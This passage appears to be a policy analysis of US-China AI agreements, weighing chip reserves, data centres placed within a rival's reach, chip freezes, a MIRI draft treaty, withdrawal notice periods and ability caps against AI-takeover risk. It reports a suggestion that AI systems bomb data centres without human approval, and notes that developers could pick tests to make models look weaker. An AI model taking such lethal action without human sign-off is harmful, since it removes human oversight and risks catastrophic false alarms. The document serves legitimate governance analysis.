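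The chip reserves would make factories matter less at first. In the plan's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If the reserves were that large, the United States would hold 160 million and China 16 million. China could then reach 5 million, the larger of the two targets used earlier, three times over without making any new chips. But one of the plan's authors describes the reserves as a lower, less frightening amount, and smaller reserves would make factories matter more.

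Negotiators could instead help the slower side by letting it keep a larger reserve of chips. Suppose only China kept a reserve, all other chips were destroyed, and both countries' fabs restarted at their 2026 output. The table shows how many H100-equivalents China would have to keep to avoid falling too far behind.

| Target | China's reserve to finish within 6 months of the United States | Within 12 months |
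|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | about 0.4 million | none |
| 5 million | about 4.7 million | about 4.3 million |

For the larger target, China would have to keep more chips than it probably has today, while the United States destroyed all of its own. No American president would agree to that. A more plausible deal would let both countries keep more than the target. Differences in factory speed would then hardly affect who reached it first, but either could reach it within weeks or months, leaving the other little time to respond.

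The slower side could also accept another form of compensation, as Japan did in 1922 when it agreed to a smaller fleet in return for a freeze on Pacific bases. For China, the equivalent might be permission to buy Korean memory, which would raise its chip output directly. The plan suggests a more modest step, adding things to the reserves that would be of little use in a race. One suggestion is to add the weights of safer but less efficient models, and chips that can run only those models.

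### Data centres within the rival's reach

The plan puts the new data centres where the other side can destroy them. American companies would build in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies in Canada. American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If either government broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the sites. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction.

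The locations are meant to make a fight less likely. The United States couldn't defend a site in Mongolia against China, so its staff would wreck the equipment as they left, and neither side would need to bomb it. If a government kept its data centres at home, it might try to defend them, or its rival might decide that destroying them was not worth it.

The scheme would make a breakout less rewarding, because the government that broke out would lose most of its computing, but it would not change how fast either country makes chips. The threat would also be more believable against China than against the United States. If China broke the deal, the United States would improve its relative position by destroying both countries' data centres, since its lead in computing would grow from 1.75 to one to ten to one. China would have to accept that ten-to-one disadvantage to punish a US breakout, as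 Forethought points out. This weakens the scheme against a US breakout, to which unequal speed already makes China vulnerable.

Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though both have governments with interests of their own. The Mongolian government, for example, might want a say in any decision to destroy a large part of the country's economy. He also doubts that deliberate vulnerability would bring stability.

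The online review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different inequality. In its scenario, Chinese leaders decide that their economy depends less on AI chips than the American one does, so they could gain by triggering the destruction on purpose. American officials would foresee this and might refuse to sign. The review also notes that radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas detecting a dangerous AI project would depend on the judgement of experts who often disagree.

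The review also finds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, and American regulators want to ban the technique. President Xi and the American president threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to specify and would gladly adopt a better idea. The co-author considers even this loose arrangement a significant improvement on having none.

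### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In a critique published in July 2026, Forethought accepts the plan's basic logic but doubts that the destruction would happen. Its estimates of how fast a race would go by the 2030s, described earlier, leave very little time to respond. If runaway progress took a week, a government that needed several days to notice a violation might already be too late. Forethought doubts that monitoring could be both fast and reliable enough against a determined state. The violator would also probably keep its new models and methods after losing its data centres, so it would begin rebuilding with a head start.

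Destroying the sites would have to be quick as well. A government planning to break out might send troops to protect its data centres, so Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces well away from those sites. If a third power such as Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then not stop a European breakout alone and would have to trust China to help. This problem could be large, since other countries would have 45% of the computing power in 2040, more than either the United States or China.

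Forethought's biggest doubt is whether a government would be willing to destroy its rival's data centres, because it would then lose its own. Fear of retaliation restrains nuclear powers in the same way. To prevent a danger that might seem uncertain, the government would be giving up something its companies and citizens used every day. A president who had inherited the deal might not believe in the danger at all.

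The plan would put fabs and robots, as well as data centres, in zones that the other side could easily destroy, because surviving fabs could quickly replace the chips and surviving robots could replace the fabs. The plan expects AI and robots to do most of the work by then, so carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia alone managed to lobby the American government into lifting export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against this kind of destruction.

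Who rebuilt faster would also depend on how much was destroyed. If both governments destroyed data centres but spared the fabs, the United States and its allies would probably replace their chips first. If they destroyed the fabs too, China's broader industrial base might give it the advantage. If they destroyed nothing, China would start the race with 20% of the world's computing power against America's 35%, a much better position than it has now. It would also have the best published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology.

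Forethought thinks China could well end up dominant in these cases. It considers this dire because a decisive Chinese lead would probably produce a single global dictator. But it still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would raise the chance of Chinese dominance.

One of Forethought's suggested fixes is that, as the stock of computing grows, highly reliable AI systems would bomb the data centres whenever they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, especially a Chinese threat that Chinese leaders would have reason not to carry out. But a false alarm could destroy a large part of an economy before anyone had checked it.

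### Limiting chips first

Under Forethought's alternative, governments would ban new chips and new fabs, holding computing steady while software slowly improves. If the deal collapsed, the race would start from roughly the amount of computing that existed when the limits began, so it would be slower and leave more time to respond.

It also argues that limiting chips first keeps more options open, because governments could later decide to build more, although that would take a while. If they built the chips first, they would have to destroy valuable property to change course, and their companies would resist.

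The AI Futures Project would rather expand computing than improve software, because ideas spread easily, while inspectors can count and guard chips. Better software would help secret projects, which have few chips of their own. Plentiful computing would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text instead of in numbers that people can't interpret. Forethought agrees that these are both advantages but isn't sure which approach is safer overall. The AI Futures Project calls its proposal "the least bad plan we currently know of".

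A freeze on chips and fabs would keep the American lead in computing near its present level. It would hurt China more, because China is counting on new fabs to catch up, and Chinese leaders would probably see it as another form of export control. The United States would also lose most of the fabs TSMC plans to build in Arizona, and would remain as dependent on Taiwan as it was when the freeze began.

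### Counting chips and capping output

The MIRI draft treaty relies on training limits and monitoring rather than mutual destruction. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and house it at declared sites that inspectors could monitor. Large data centres could stay in place under the same owners, but owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them.

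Keeping the existing chips would leave both countries able to rebuild quickly, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They write that if governments instead closed down the chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they hope that strong monitoring and political will would be enough. Gathering the chips in known places would also make it easier for others to disable them if a government broke the rules.

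The articles on production matter more for the difference in speed. An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth. If chips last five years and the council allowed only replacements, the United States could replace 2.8 million H100-equivalents a year and China 400,000, based on their stocks in late 2025. The US figure is about an eighth of Nvidia's output this year, and the Chinese figure is a little under half of Huawei's.

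Such a limit would cut American supply much more than Chinese supply, but the ratio of the two stocks would stay at seven to one. It would also limit the fabs' output but not their capacity. If the agreement ended soon, TSMC could return to full production, and the United States would regain its present rebuilding speed. After ten years, TSMC would probably have converted or closed many of the unused lines, and the difference in speed between the countries might be much smaller.

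The draft has stricter rules for chipmaking machines than for chips. Any sale of these machines, even within one country, would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many. They worry particularly about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves.

American officials could therefore veto SMIC's purchases of Dutch or Chinese machines, and Chinese officials could veto TSMC's purchases of equipment for a new fab in Arizona. These vetoes would tend to freeze the chip industry where it is. China would lose more, because forecasts that it will catch up depend on expansion.

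Leaving the treaty would be harder than leaving most others. A government would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send its registered chips and chipmaking machines abroad to places the council approved or make them permanently unusable. If it complied, it would have almost nothing left to rebuild with, so how fast it could once have rebuilt would hardly matter.

A government leaving in order to race would be unlikely to destroy its own fabs first. But the treaty would also require its members to refuse nearly all sales of chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders. If the United States left and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands stayed, American companies would lose most of their supply, whereas China would still have SMIC if it left. The rule would therefore restrain the faster rebuilder more than the slower one, if America's allies put the treaty before their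 alliance with Washington.

Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed. Under the draft, other members could respond to a country's dangerous AI work with measures ranging from sanctions to military attack, even after that country had left. That threat is much weaker against the United States or China than against a small state. The draft's notes mention the options of giving each country switches to shut off the other's chips, or moving important equipment to third countries, as Plan A would.

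### How much notice is enough?

Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving the agreement. That is fairly short by past standards. New START required three months, the 1991 START treaty six and the Washington naval treaty two years. Other researchers studied 86 international agreements, and about 28% had a notice period shorter than four months.

Finke chose the figure with a third country in mind. In his example, a state outside the agreement has been far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction took about four months, so the members could leave in time to stay ahead. In this case a long notice period would be dangerous, because it would keep the members in the agreement while the outsider caught up.

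Between the United States and China the problem runs the other way, because a short notice period would give the slower rebuilder too little time. Suppose the remaining country may start rebuilding on the day it receives the notice, while the departing country has to wait until the period ends. If the departing country needs B months to rebuild, the other needs C, and the notice period is N months, the departing country will finish ahead by

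C − B − N months

If both countries had destroyed their chips but kept their fabs, the United States would need about 3 months to reach 500,000 H100-equivalents and China about 15. Four months' notice from the United States would reduce its lead from 12 months to 8. For 5 million H100-equivalents, the same notice would reduce the lead only from about 70 months to 66. If China left instead, the United States would finish first even if China gave no notice.

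Unequal notice periods could offset the difference in speed. The United States might have to give a year's notice and China none, which would make the race to the smaller target roughly equal. Negotiators would have to agree on the target and on both countries' speeds, and those estimates would go out of date every year. The Senate might also object to a treaty that let China leave sooner. A simpler version would set the same terms for both countries, with a long notice period if one left alone and a short one if both left together because an outsider was catching up.

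Notice also helps only if the remaining government uses it. If that government were still bound by the treaty until the last day, it could do little except negotiate and plan. If leaders believed that a crisis over Taiwan would cut off chip deliveries within weeks, they would be very unlikely to wait a year.

Finke would prefer the limits to end gradually, with the permitted computing rising in steps as countries became better prepared for the risks. A ceiling on the number of chips could rise the same way. If it rose by 73,000 H100-equivalents a month, Huawei could only just keep pace at its 2026 output, while American companies would need less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The United States could not then use its speed advantage while it stayed in the agreement, but it would still have that advantage if it left.

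### A limit on ability alone

Negotiators could also limit only AI's abilities and leave chips unrestricted. Finke's examples of abilities that an agreement might ban include an AI copying itself without human help and carrying out cyberattacks above a certain level of skill. Some AI companies already have similar safety policies.

A limit on what AI models can do would target the danger directly, whereas the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer this kind of limit, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A company could therefore break the limit by accident and find out only afterwards.

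Deciding whether a model had exceeded the limit would also be hard. Finke notes that no one has yet defined ability levels that would hold up against developers trying to evade them. The choice of tests can greatly change the result. The tests DeepSeek chose put its model about two months behind the American frontier, while the US government's tests put it about eight months behind. Under a ceiling, developers would have a reason to choose tests on which their models did badly, since a low score would let them keep improving the models.

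Kaplan doubts that perplexity solves this. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), he gave the company's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. A model trained this way can become much better at writing software or doing research without predicting ordinary text any better.

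A cap on AI models' ability, even one measured perfectly, wouldn't limit chips, power or fabs. American companies would reach the cap first, and Chinese companies, three to eight months behind, could then close the gap between the best models while the gap in computing power kept growing. Epoch expects Nvidia's output in 2028 to be nearly a hundred times Huawei's if Huawei is limited to Chinese memory. Each country could use its chips to serve customers without exceeding the cap.

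If the agreement then failed, the United States would have a much larger computing advantage than it has today. China would also have more than enough chips for a modest target, so both governments could start quickly, and the response window would shrink as it does in Gan's model. A limit on ability alone would therefore suit the United States, the faster rebuilder, which would temporarily give up some of its lead in models but keep the means to regain it.

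Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A as a limit on AI ability combined with control of chips. Both countries would raise the limit together, by the same amount, and inspectors would track every new chip from the factory to a licensed data centre. The plan also limits economic growth, because differences in growth rates compound, as they would between chip industries. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, even if neither country broke the rules on AI. Governments would therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that they could all monitor, and would cap it at one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for computing.
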